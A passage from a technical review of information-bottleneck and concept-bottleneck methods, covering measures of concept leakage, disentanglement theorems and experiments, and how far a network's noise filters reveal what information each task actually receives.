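To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties from the list of concepts. They trained one classifier to predict a withheld property from the true concept labels, and another to predict it from the labels and the code together. Leakage is how much adding the code reduces uncertainty about the property, as a percentage of the property's total uncertainty.

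On MPI3D, a set of controlled pictures of single objects, the task was to name the object's shape. The concepts included colour and size but not horizontal position, and the researchers selected pictures in which the concepts and horizontal position together determined the shape. They set up 3DShapes the same way, but withheld the colours of the floor and wall. The other three data sets contain photographs: CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, CUB has bird species, and AwA2 has other animals. Each cell in the table gives the average leakage of withheld properties that help with the task, then the accuracy of the answers, both in per cent.

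| Model | MPI3D | 3DShapes | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 | 1.5 / 91.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 90.6 |
| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 0.9 / 90.1 |
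| Minimal, high γ | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

The penalty removed the measured leakage on the two controlled data sets, but accuracy collapsed as well. On CIFAR-10 it removed very little leakage. Concept accuracy hardly changed at high γ, staying at 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds. At every γ, the penalty also eliminated withheld properties that were irrelevant to the task, such as scene orientation in 3DShapes. The ordinary concept model had a leakage of 20.6% for that property, even though it was no use for the task.

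The leakage measure can miss a good deal of leaked information. At low γ, measured leakage on 3DShapes was only 2.5%, yet the network classified every shape correctly. Models that answered from yes-or-no concept predictions got only 29.7% right, so the code must still have carried the shape. The measure covers one withheld property at a time, and the shape may depend on the combination of floor and wall colour without revealing much about either colour alone.

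Part of the leakage on CIFAR-10 may come from the network's mistakes. Suppose a coordinate carries only the network's best guess at a concept, and the guess is wrong for 15% of pictures whichever label is correct. The coordinate still carries 0.61 bits about the picture beyond the true label, because comparing the two shows whether the network got that picture wrong. This can add up over 64 concepts. A penalty can remove this information only by making the guesses better or the concepts unreadable. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on varied data and suggest that it depends on the encoder's capacity.

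The penalty's weight, γ, also matters. Suppose a code could carry one more bit of information about the answer that no concept covers. If the quantities in the loss are exact, carrying that bit lowers the loss by 1 through better prediction and raises it by γ through the penalty. Training should therefore keep the bit if γ is below 1 and drop it if γ is above 1. On the controlled data sets, the weights were 1, 3 and 5, and accuracy fell sharply between 1 and 3. On the photographs, no weight exceeded 0.5. The training algorithm, as printed, leaves the factor ½ out of the penalty, which would move the break-even point to 0.5, but no weight used on the photographs was above that either. The experiments on photographs therefore did not test a penalty strong enough to remove information that helped with the answer.

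To test interventions, Almudévar and colleagues corrected a growing share of the concepts and measured the error in the answers. On the CIFAR-10 and CUB photographs, the minimal models with low and medium γ improved the most, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. In ordinary concept models, correcting many concepts could increase the error, probably because it erased leaked information that the label predictor relied on. On AwA2, where leakage was already low, all the methods did about equally well. These tests measure whether correct concepts lead to better answers, but not whether a coordinate affects only the property it is named after, as the stricter intervention test requires.

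### Charging for the whole concept layer

Galliamov and colleagues penalise the total information I(X;T) between the input and the layer of concept coordinates. They add two small components to an existing concept model to produce a mean and a noise spread for each concept, and they derive two versions of the penalty.

One version estimates the rate directly, using the ratio of a code's probability given its own input to its average probability given a random batch of other inputs. It adds β times the logarithm of this ratio to the ordinary loss, so a larger β means more compression.

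The other version replaces the rate with a bound, which leaves only the error in the answer and (1 − β) times the mismatch between predicted and true concepts. Neither term grows with the rate. The implementation also includes an estimate of the concepts' entropy, computed by summing the logs of their spreads σ, so training rewards wider noise, much as the physicists' filter loss did. At first this term disrupted the encoder, and accuracy on the birds was 60.8%. Accuracy rose to 72.6% once Galliamov and colleagues stopped the term from adjusting the encoder.

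They tested what they count as six families of concept models. "Soft" models pass on each concept's value as a number, while "hard" models pass on only a yes or no. ProbCBM predicts a distribution for each concept, IntCEM gives each concept several coordinates and is trained for interventions, and AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with the estimated rate penalty. aPY is a set of varied object photographs. The last column gives a leakage score for individual concepts on the bird dataset, where lower is better.

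| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | 65.0 → 65.5 | 85.3 → 85.6 | – | 4.31 → 2.56 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4 → 69.1 | 83.6 → 83.4 | – | 3.77 → 3.69 |
| Soft, joint | 70.8 → 72.6 | 87.6 → 87.4 | 79.7 → 86.0 | 4.69 → 2.00 |
| Soft, independent | 63.9 → 64.6 | 85.2 → 85.3 | 79.2 → 84.8 | – |
| ProbCBM | 71.8 → 73.4 | 88.0 → 88.3 | 86.3 → 86.8 | 4.30 → 2.57 |
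| IntCEM | 75.9 → 77.3 | 88.4 → 88.6 | 86.9 → 87.7 | 8.74 → 6.07 |
| AR-CBM | 76.1 → 77.4 | 88.4 → 87.9 | 87.3 → 87.9 | 3.90 → 2.72 |

Accuracy rose with the penalty for every model on CUB and aPY. On AwA2, three of the seven models did slightly worse, so the abstract's claim that the penalised models "consistently outperform" the originals is too strong. The figures without the penalty are the published ones rather than new runs, although Galliamov and colleagues say their own checks agreed closely. Training length mattered more than the penalty. With ten times as much training, the soft joint model reached 79.5% on CUB without the penalty and 81.0% with it.

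The leakage score measures how well one coordinate predicts the other concepts, compared with how well the true labels predict each other. The penalty lowered the score for every model, though only marginally for the hard independent one. Removing the most predictive half of the concepts raised the soft joint model's score to 16.29 without the penalty and 13.23 with it. The missing concepts thus added far more leakage than the penalty removed.

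Galliamov and colleagues also simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels, rather than having people correct them. Accuracy, averaged over a growing number of corrections, rose from 54.4% to 64.6% on the birds and from 84.8% to 92.2% on AwA2.

It is less clear that the limit on information caused these gains. On the birds, the soft joint model's accuracy stayed between 72.4% and 72.9% as β varied from 0.1 to 0.9, and Galliamov and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive. The version whose entropy term never adjusts the encoder did about as well as the one with the estimated rate. Galliamov and colleagues also found that, contrary to their expectation, ordinary concept models compressed the input more than the penalised ones did, although IntCEM with the estimated penalty behaved as predicted. They suggest that ordinary models "over-compress" and discard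 useful features. If so, a code with a lower rate had more leakage, which makes the total rate a poor guide to leakage. The noise in the concept layer could explain some of the improvement. A run with the noisy layer and β = 0 would help settle this, but the tests of β started at 0.1.

### Why one penalty lowers accuracy and the other seems to raise it

The two penalties are more closely related than they look. For a code T and the full set of concept labels C,

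β · I(X;T) = β · I(T;C) + β · I(X;T|C).

A limit on total information therefore penalizes information beyond the labels, as Almudévar and colleagues want, but it also penalizes information about the labelled concepts. Training keeps a concept as long as the reward for predicting it is larger than this penalty.

The penalties differ in how they treat leakage between labelled concepts. Suppose mass and charge are both labelled, and the network stores m + q/2 in the coordinate for mass and q in the coordinate for charge. A penalty on the layer's total information is the same for this mixed code as for one that stores m and q separately, because both carry 3 bits. The penalty by Almudévar and colleagues is one bit higher for the mixed code, because it compares each coordinate with its own label. Noise may still discourage the mixed code under a total penalty, because including the charge leaves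 smaller gaps between the values stored for neighbouring masses.

If some concepts are missing, removing all leakage must limit accuracy. The label predictor receives only what the true concept labels determine, so it cannot do better than the best guess from those labels. This explains the fall to about 25% on MPI3D. Almudévar and colleagues do not see such a loss as a defect, since it means the answers depend less on unnamed properties.

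Galliamov and colleagues used β = 0.5 in their main experiments. By the earlier reckoning, that value makes it worth keeping a bit that helps with the answer but belongs to no concept, and worth discarding one that helps with neither the answer nor the concepts. Such a penalty can reduce overfitting without removing the leaked information that makes the answers more accurate. The bird results are compatible with this, since the minimal model with low γ also scored slightly higher than the ordinary concept model, at 78.3% against 77.6%. The two papers disagree mainly because Almudévar and colleagues deliberately withheld useful properties and continued to penalise leakage after accuracy had begun to fall.

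Galliamov and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain their gains. It states that their model has a tighter bound on its error on new data, provided that

β < 1 / (2 · √(2N · A)),

where N is the number of training examples and A is at least log(2√N/δ) for a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, β would have to be below about 0.004, and more examples lower the limit further. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiments, which used values of 0.1 and above.

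### A separate code for everything else

Supervised disentangling needs only one kind of label, the answer itself. The network learns two codes, T for what is relevant to the label Y and S for the rest of the input. Pan and colleagues minimise

−I(T;Y) − I(X;S,Y) + I(S;T).

The first term makes T predict the label. The second makes S and the label together sufficient to reconstruct the input, so S must hold everything the label leaves out. The third penalises any overlap between the codes. A discriminator network learns to distinguish genuine pairs of S and T from pairs that combine codes of different inputs, and the encoder reduces the overlap by learning to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable.

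If the label is the particle's charge, the best solution stores the charge in T and the mass and position in S, for a loss of −1 − 6 + 0 = −7 bits. Storing the mass in T as well adds 2 bits of overlap. Pan and colleagues prove that T contains exactly the label's information at the minimum, with no β to tune.

The names still apply only to T. In handwritten digits, S might hold the size and slant of the writing in any arrangement, and the meaning of S can depend on the digit. Suppose left and right slants are equally common for every digit, and a coordinate of S records a left slant as 1 for a 4 but as 0 for a 7. That coordinate is still independent of the digit, and together with the digit it determines the slant, so it achieves the same loss as a coordinate with one consistent meaning.

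Dang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Representation Learning with Transmitted Information Bottleneck*, replace the discriminator, which makes training unstable, with an objective that ordinary gradient descent can handle:

−[I(X;T,S) + I(T;Y)] + β · [I(X;T) + I(X;S) + I(X;Y)].

This objective does not by itself keep the rest of the input out of T. In the particle example, storing the charge in T and the rest in S gives −7 + 7β. Storing everything in T and leaving S empty gives the same value, because the compression term adds the two rates. The theorem that T is minimal assumes that T carries no more information than the label. Dang and colleagues say that they separate groups of coordinates, and that giving each one a specific meaning would require "enormous external knowledge".

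### Limits on inputs that already have names

In a table of measurements, the inputs have names before training starts. The distributed information bottleneck, which Kieran Murphy and Dani Bassett have applied to the study of complex systems, gives each named input Xᵢ its own encoder and noisy code Uᵢ. A shared decoder predicts the answer from all the codes, and training minimises

H(Y|U₁, …, Uₙ) + β · Σ I(Xᵢ;Uᵢ).

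Each code depends on only one input, so it cannot carry information that its input does not contain. The separate rates show how much information the decoder receives from each measurement. If the task is to decide whether a particle's mass is above 2, the best code for mass carries one bit and the code for charge carries none. A person can also see that the code for mass merges the values 1 with 2 and 3 with 4.

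The rates do not show how the decoder combines its inputs. If the answer is whether two switches are in the same position, the network needs one bit from each switch, the same as if the answer were both positions. If two measurements always agree, the penalty is the same whichever one the network uses, so a measurement with a rate of zero may still be related to the answer. For pictures, the named inputs would be pixels, which are not what people want to know about.

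### Properties that nobody named

A correct label does not show what evidence the network used. Raman and colleagues give the example of a coordinate for "red fruit" that responds to a fruit bowl. If every bowl in the training data held red fruit and no red fruit lay anywhere else, the coordinate would match its label exactly and incur no leakage penalty. To detect such errors, they change parts of a picture that should not affect a concept, for instance by covering the region that belongs to another concept, and check whether the prediction changes. They report that many concept models in practical use fail such tests, and that failures occur even when the training data contain no misleading correlations.

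The more basic objection is that people can label only the quantities they have thought of. In the experiment with charged particles, a single encoder stored the product of the two charges because the tasks needed nothing else about them. If a physicist had labelled each charge in advance, the network would not have found this shorter description.

Almudévar and colleagues concede that no finite list of concepts will fully describe an arbitrarily complex task. But the penalty can show when a list is incomplete. If accuracy falls from 99.9% to 24.9% once the penalty removes the leakage, the named concepts were not enough to explain the original answers. This test works only if the penalty does remove the leakage, which it did not do on CIFAR-10.

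Interventions provide another check. Galliamov and colleagues argue that if the concepts are good, accuracy should approach 100% as a person corrects more of them. To test this, they replaced some of the 112 bird concepts with random values. With the estimated rate penalty, accuracy averaged over the corrections fell from 64.6% to 59.4% when they replaced 16 concepts, and to 29.3% when they replaced 64. Low average accuracy therefore indicates a poor list of concepts, but it does not show which concept is missing.

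A language model can make the list longer. GPT-3 generated the 143 attributes available for CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues used 64 of them as concepts in their experiment. This saves people from thinking up names, although the model's suggestions still come from properties that people have written about.

Almudévar and colleagues propose an additional coordinate for information that the task needs but the named concepts don't cover, though they have not yet tested it. The network could also copy named concepts into this coordinate, so the design would need a further penalty like the overlap term that Pan and colleagues use. A person could then scramble the extra coordinate and count how many answers change. This would measure how much the network relies on unnamed properties, without identifying them.

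## Does the objective determine the axes?

All sides agree that a bottleneck limits how much information a code carries. They disagree about whether anything in training makes the network store one factor per coordinate, since coordinates that mix factors could hold the same information.

### The exact rate has no axes

Suppose a one-to-one function g turns the code T into another code g(T), for example by rotating it. Anyone who has g(T) can undo g and recover T. Since processing cannot create information, neither code can carry more than the other about the input X or the target Y:

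I(X;g(T)) = I(X;T) and I(g(T);Y) = I(T;Y).

When codes are continuous, a smooth g stretches or squeezes the space around each one, which divides both p(t|x) and p(t) by the same number. Mutual information depends only on the ratio of the two, so this number cancels and the mutual information stays the same.

A one-to-one relabelling of the code therefore leaves both terms of the bottleneck objective unchanged, whatever β is and whichever term it multiplies. If a code that stores mass and charge separately minimises the exact objective, so does every such relabelling of it. More data, longer training or a larger β cannot make any of these codes score better on the objective than the others.

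Training can still favour some codes, because real networks cannot produce every relabelling. Relabelling a noisy code also changes the shape of its noise, so an encoder that can only add independent noise to each coordinate may be unable to produce the relabelled code. This restriction is why β-VAEs tend to learn coordinates that change the output in orthogonal directions. The prior, the architecture and the tasks can also favour some axes over others.

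### Turning the code by 45 degrees

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. An aligned code stores them as they are, and a turned code stores U = (X₁+X₂)/√2 and V = (X₁−X₂)/√2, which are also independent with variance 1. Each coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.2 before decoding.

Suppose the decoder's task needs both quantities. Each coordinate passes ½ · log₂ 6 = 1.29 bits, so each code sends 2.58 bits. The decoder of the turned code can rotate its input back by 45 degrees. Two independent Gaussian errors of equal variance remain independent, with the same variance, when they are rotated together. This decoder therefore gets the same kind of signal as the aligned code's decoder and can answer just as accurately, so neither rate nor accuracy favours either code for this task.

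A second task that uses only X₁, again with noise variance 0.2, requires one coordinate of the aligned code, at 1.29 bits. In the turned code, X₁ = (U+V)/√2. As with the rotated code for mass and charge, the decoder requires both coordinates at the original precision, for a total of 2.58 bits. The additional 1.29 bits are about X₂, which this task does not use. Sending only U would not be enough, because even a noiseless U leaves half the variance of X₁ unexplained.

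The table extends the calculation to other angles. It gives the fewest bits the second decoder needs to estimate X₁ equally well when its filter can use a separate noise level for each coordinate.

| Angle of the code | 0° | 5° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits sent for X₁ | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.95 | 2.38 | 2.58 |

The penalty thus discourages a large misalignment much more than a small one. At 5 degrees the code sends only 0.03 bits more than at perfect alignment, so a trained network could easily stay slightly misaligned.

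The result also requires independent noise in the filter. A filter with correlated noise could add very large noise along the direction of X₂ in the turned code and keep the variance along X₁ at 0.2. It would then send only 1.29 bits, so the two codes would tie again. Machado de Freitas and colleagues expect the independent noise in their filters to encourage the encoder to separate its coordinates, so that each task can rely on a few of them.

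### When tasks isolate a variable

These two tasks determine where the code stores X₁, but where it stores X₂ is less certain. Suppose the second coordinate holds X₁+X₂ instead of X₂. The decoder for X₁ still needs one coordinate and the other decoder still needs two, so the number of coordinates doesn't distinguish the codes. Only the noise does, because recovering both quantities as precisely as before now requires the second decoder to receive at least 3.45 bits instead of 2.58.

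A group of tasks isolates a variable when it is the only variable they all require. Here both tasks require X₁, but no group of tasks has only X₂ in common. The same rule explains the three results that Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues obtained with communicating agents.

In the grid world, one decoder had to learn x and y, another y and z, and the third x and z, each from two of the three coordinates. If two smooth coordinates determine x and y, they cannot also vary with z. The first decoder's coordinates therefore depend only on x and y, and the second decoder's only on y and z. Because there are only three coordinates, these two decoders must share one, and it can depend only on y. By the same argument, another coordinate depends only on x and the third only on z, although every task involved a pair of positions. The argument does not determine the coordinates' scale, so the network could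 store x and z nonlinearly, and it did.

The decoders for the first qubit and for joint measurements share three Bloch components, so the network could mix those components. Adding a decoder that predicted only measurements along the first qubit's x axis would favor a representation that isolates the x component.

In the charged-particle example, decoders 3 and 4 needed different masses but the same electric force. Because the force was the only information both needed, the network isolated the product of the charges, which determines the force, rather than the individual charges.

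To isolate every factor in this way, for any two factors, each must be needed by some task that doesn't need the other. Sperner's theorem (1928) implies that three decoders can meet this condition for at most three factors, four decoders for at most six, and five for at most ten. Isolating all 15 numbers of the qubit pair would therefore take at least six decoders, but the experiment had three.

### The impossibility theorem

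Without tasks, the data may not determine the axes either. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, consider d factors z₁, …, z_d, where d is at least 2 and the joint density is the product of the separate densities. They prove that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the range of the factors onto itself, with two properties:

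- f(z) has the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere, for every i and j.

The second property means that a small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z).

Such a function is easy to build for a shape whose horizontal and vertical positions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The function converts each position to the value at the same percentile of a standard Gaussian, rotates the pair by 45 degrees counterclockwise, and converts the results back to percentiles. It maps the position (0.9, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.82). Moving the shape vertically to (0.9, 0.9) changes both new coordinates, giving (0.5, 0.97). Yet over all pictures, the new coordinates are also independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

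A decoder that first inverts f can produce exactly the same pictures from the new coordinates. The pictures alone therefore cannot show which pair generated them, and a code that matches one pair completely mixes the coordinates of the other. The usual penalties do not distinguish the pairs either, because f changes neither the exact rate nor the total correlation, and a prior that fits z fits f(z) equally well.

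The theorem assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes that the method receives only unlabelled inputs and that the process generating them can take any form. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions* does not contradict the theorem, since the noise in such a network favours some decoders over others and may disfavour one that has to undo f. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem does not account for the structure of real data, which might lead a network to the true factors in practice. Anyone relying on this would still have to show that the network's bias matches the data.

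### 12,600 networks

Locatello and colleagues tested how well such preferences work. They compared six methods: the β-VAE, the version with a growing budget, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, and two versions of DIP-VAE, which pushes the coordinates to be uncorrelated. They trained each method at six penalty strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds per combination, for a total of 12,600 networks. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. Every network had the same architecture, with ten coordinates and independent Gaussian noise.

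The choice of method alone explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

Strength and seed together matter more than the choice of method, as Locatello and colleagues conclude, but the method's 37% is larger than the 22 percentage points that strength added. The shares also depend on the strengths tested, which the researchers fixed in advance. The comparison shows that the published changes to the penalty did not reliably separate factors. Because all six methods used independent noise, it cannot test whether this noise helps to separate them.

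*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) added an eighth data set, made up of robot-arm images, which brought the total above 14,000 networks. The shares stayed at 37% and 59%. It also tested whether someone could choose a good setting without labels for the data at hand. The researchers picked the method and penalty strength that scored best in one case and tried them with another seed. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected network.

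| | Same data set | Another data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same disentanglement score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Another disentanglement score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Labels on one data set therefore helped little in choosing a setting for another, and they cannot show which random seeds happen to score well there. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and penalty size, also showed no consistent relation to the scores.

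Training penalizes the noisy values of the code, but people usually inspect the means. The study also found that a stronger penalty in the β-VAE made the noisy coordinates less correlated, as intended, but made their means more correlated. One possible reason is that the noise hides the correlation. Suppose the mean of one coordinate has variance 1 and the coordinate has little noise, while the mean of another is always a twentieth of the first and its noise has variance 1. The means are perfectly correlated, but the noisy values have a correlation of only about 0.05. The prior acts on the noisy values, so it does little to reduce the correlation between the means.

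### What later work added

Most research after the theorem dropped one of its assumptions. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* recounts that some researchers gave the network weak supervision or auxiliary information, while others restricted the functions that could have generated the data. One semi-supervised method uses a few examples labeled with the true factors. Simon and colleagues instead restricted the functions by requiring a decoder with orthogonal directions.

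A little extra information, such as which inputs are related, may be enough to determine the axes. Suppose we train the network on pairs of pictures known to differ in a single factor, such as the shape at (0.9, 0.5) and at (0.9, 0.9). Only one coordinate changes between these two pictures in the true code, while both change in the relabelled code, from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.97, 0.5). The two codes explain the separate pictures equally well, but a preference for few changes within a pair selects the true code.

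Tasks are another source of such information. In the next two results, each task comes with correct answers, so the impossibility theorem does not apply.

### Few coordinates for each task

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* provides a theorem for tasks in which the answer depends on one or more weighted sums of a few true factors. The network learns one encoder for all tasks and a separate set of weights for each. It has to fit every task perfectly, and no task may use more coordinates than it has relevant factors.

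The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and a continuous encoder. Each coordinate then stores exactly one factor, with only the order and scale left open, under these conditions:

- The distribution of the answers reveals the weighted sums behind them.
- The factors vary in every direction, and so do the weights across the tasks.
- Among tasks that use the same factors, the weights do not favour special proportions, such as exact equality.
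- For each factor, the tasks that do not use it together use all the others.

The last condition applies the rule about overlapping needs to every factor, so for any two factors, some task requires the first but not the second. The condition on proportions is a precise version of the physicists' remark that almost no sensible question depends on m+q alone. If such questions were common, a coordinate for m+q would reduce the number of transmissions.

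The proof first shows that a code that fits all the tasks must be an invertible linear mixture of the factors, then counts how many coordinates each task uses. For example, there might be three equally common kinds of task, one needing x and y, one y and z, and one x and z. A separated code uses two coordinates for each. If the first coordinate stores x+y instead of x, the tasks that need x and z must also use the y coordinate to recover x. The average number of coordinates per task rises from 2 to 2.33, which exceeds the limit. The last condition ensures that any code that mixes the factors makes some task use an extra coordinate in this way.

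Unlike the impossibility theorem, this result allows the factors to depend on each other, but it requires the limit on how the predictors use the coordinates. The same work proves that if the predictors are unrestricted weighted sums, replacing the coordinates with an invertible linear mixture of them leaves the fitted answers unchanged, so fitting the tasks cannot determine the axes by itself.

A penalty on the number of coordinates used is as hard to train with as an on/off filter, so the practical method penalizes the sizes of the weights instead. The encoder could lower this penalty by making its coordinates larger and the weights smaller, so the method also normalizes the code. The experiments used 3D Shapes images, with answers computed as sparse weighted sums of the factors plus noise.

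For comparison, they trained a version that penalized the squares of the weights, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero. They then tried to separate the resulting code with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. Except at very large penalties, every version learned a linear mixture of the true factors. The sparse version also aligned its coordinates with the factors at some penalty strengths, even when the factors were strongly correlated. Independent component analysis did much worse in that case, as expected of a method that assumes independence.

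The researchers did not study how to choose the penalty strength. They point out that accuracy on new examples cannot be used to choose it, because a mixed code can fit just as well as a separated one.

### Many tasks and no penalty

Vafidis and colleagues did not use a bottleneck or limit how many coordinates a task uses. In their proof, they locate a hidden point by its distances from the tasks' boundaries, and they get those distances from the network's probabilities.

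Suppose the network receives four observations, each with noise of standard deviation 0.2, so that their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the network gives a probability of 84% that the point lies above a boundary, its estimate must be one standard deviation, or 0.1, above that boundary. A probability of 97.7% puts the estimate 0.2 above. The result also holds approximately for imperfect networks. If their errors on different tasks are independent and average to zero, the error in the recovered position shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks.

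In the main experiments, two factors determined a point in a square. A fixed random network scrambled 20 noisy observations of the point. A recurrent network updated its internal code after each observation and had to classify the point for all tasks at once. Vafidis and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the code's 64 coordinates to each factor, using only points from three quarters of the square, then used these sums to predict the factors in the fourth quarter. Across five networks, the predictions explained a median of 96% of the variance in the factors, compared with 97% when the fit used all four quarters.

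In further experiments, networks recovered the factors poorly when there were fewer tasks than factors. A small version of GPT-2, a transformer like those used in language models, recovered two factors very well from two tasks, while recurrent networks improved as the number of tasks grew. Noisier training data also helped, and with enough noise, training on three tasks could work as well as training on twelve. As the theory predicts, the recurrent network did not form the same map of the square when trained without noise.

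Vafidis and colleagues contrast their work with the sparse-predictor theorem because they obtained disentangled codes without a sparsity constraint. But their definition of "disentangled" allows a coordinate to mix factors, and individual coordinates in both architectures did. One would expect this mixing if nothing limits how many coordinates each task uses.

### What a penalty adds to varied tasks

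The comparison on 3D Shapes, where the tasks stayed the same and only the treatment of the weights changed, is the best evidence that limiting what each task uses can align the factors with the coordinates. However, it supports limits on use in general, and it did not test noise filters or flexible decoders like those the physicists used.

With flexible decoders, penalising bits has an advantage over penalising the number of coordinates, because it discourages packing several positions into one coordinate. In the 12×12×12 grid, the encoder could pack two positions by storing 12x + y. The three decoders would then receive five coordinates in total instead of six, so penalising the count would favour packing. But a decoder that needs y and z would have to receive the whole packed value to work out y, including 3.58 bits about x that it does not need. Even if the decoder for x and z could receive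 x without y, the packed code would send 25.1 bits in total, against 21.5 for separate positions.

A penalty on the whole code does not discourage packing in this way, but it can still remove information that no task needs. Varied tasks alone do not ensure that this information is removed.

Designers rarely know in advance whether their tasks overlap in the right way, but they may be able to tell from a trained network. If the weights meet the conditions of the sparse-predictor theorem, the tasks use the coordinates of the best code in the same pattern as the true factors, even where the code mixes some of those factors. Coordinates that go to exactly the same tasks, as the three for a single qubit did, could therefore be mixtures. The tasks favor keeping two coordinates separate if each goes to some task that the other doesn't. With noise filters, this check depends on using the learned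 noise to identify which tasks receive a coordinate.

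## Does the noise show what was transmitted?

Someone who oversees a multi-task network would like to read its noise filters as a list of what each task uses. Low noise on a coordinate would mean that the task uses it, and high noise that it doesn't. The filters designed by the physicists Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues suit this reading because each must stay the same for every input and question. The physicists require this because they regard the choice of what to send as a property of the theory, not of a single example.

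The list can still mislead an overseer, even when training has gone exactly as intended. A noise level limits how much information one coordinate passes, averaged over inputs, but the overseer wants to know which facts a decoder can obtain.

### Noise without a scale

Suppose the encoder doubles a coordinate, each filter doubles its noise on that coordinate, and each decoder halves what it receives. The decoders get the same values as before, so neither information nor accuracy changes. But the physicists' filter loss, −Σ log σ, falls by ln 2 (about 0.69) for each filter, and nothing in the loss prevents another doubling.

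Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues expect the decoder's sensitivity to noise to stop the noise from growing, but it can't if the signal grows too. When they read the filters, they compare σ with the coordinate's spread, which corrects the list but doesn't remove the incentive to increase the noise.

The cut-off also matters. In their plots for the charged particles, they treat any positive value as complete blocking. If the plots show the logarithm of the noise relative to the signal's spread, then at zero the two have equal variance, and half a bit still gets through.

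The learned prior of Machado de Freitas and colleagues removes the incentive because its spread ξ grows with the signal and the noise. Once the prior is at its optimum, log₂(ξ/σ) is the coordinate's Gaussian rate in bits, which makes it a better number for a person to read than σ.

Their measure of how much two tasks differ uses the logarithms of the noise variances directly. The scale cancels because both tasks receive the same coordinate, but the measure treats equal ratios of noise variance as equal differences, however much information they remove. Noise variances of 0.01 and 1 are 4.6 apart, and so are variances of 100 and 10,000. With a signal of variance 1, raising the noise variance from 0.01 to 1 removes 2.8 bits, while raising it from 100 to 10,000 removes less than 0.01 bit. Two tasks that both ignore a coordinate can therefore look very different. Comparing rates would avoid this.

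### A hundred faint copies

Large noise reduces the information in a coordinate without removing it all, and the small amounts left in many coordinates can add up. In a hypothetical example, an encoder stores the same signal, with variance 1, in 100 coordinates, and a filter adds independent noise of variance 100 to each. Each coordinate then carries only 0.007 bit, so a person would call it blocked. But when the decoder averages all 100, the independent errors largely cancel, leaving noise of variance 1, and the average carries half a bit.

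The table extends the example to other numbers of copies. The third column gives the sum of the penalties on the separate coordinates under a learned prior. The last column shows how often a decoder would correctly predict a yes-or-no property if the encoder stored it as +1 or −1.

| Copies | Bits received together | Sum of penalties | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 54% |
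| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 7.18 | 99.9% |

A single clean coordinate with noise variance 1 would give the decoder the same signal as the 100 copies, with a penalty of 0.5 bit instead of 0.72. The extra 0.22 bit comes from the dependence among the noisy copies, which the penalty counts as if it were information. A network that fully minimises the objective will therefore not make copies, provided that β (here the weight on the rate) is positive, the noise on a single coordinate can shrink, and the decoder can ignore the other 99. The physicists' loss is also lower for the clean code, as long as the unused coordinates can have slightly more noise than σ = 10 without disturbing the decoder.

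Training may not get that far. At β = 0.01, giving up the copies lowers the loss by only 0.002 bit, so training only weakly pushes the network away from a copied code once it has learned one. Other parts of the design can directly reward copying. In the network that Machado de Freitas and colleagues trained on faces, each decoder starts with dropout, which sets a random half of the received values to zero at every training step. A fact stored in one coordinate is therefore missing half the time, compared with about once in a thousand steps for a fact stored in ten. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, found that other types of noise also improved a deep network, partly by spreading information across its code.

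The remedy is to add up the rates of all the blocked coordinates. If the filter's noise is independent, the sum is an upper limit on what they can carry together. The 256 coordinates in the code for faces, at 0.007 bit each, could carry up to 1.8 bits, while the answer to any of the yes-or-no questions about the face requires at most 1 bit.

### A blocked coordinate is not a blocked fact

Suppose mass and charge are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A filter blocks the charge coordinate and passes the mass coordinate with noise variance 0.01. From the mass coordinate alone, the decoder can predict 80% of the variance in charge, or 1.17 bits. The list correctly shows that the decoder does not receive the charge coordinate, but this does not mean the decoder has no information about charge.

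The mass coordinate contains no information beyond the mass, so it is minimal even by the definition for correlated factors. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to keep a fact, such as a person's gender, out of a decision. They would have to train a separate network to predict that fact from everything the decoder receives, using examples in which the fact is known.

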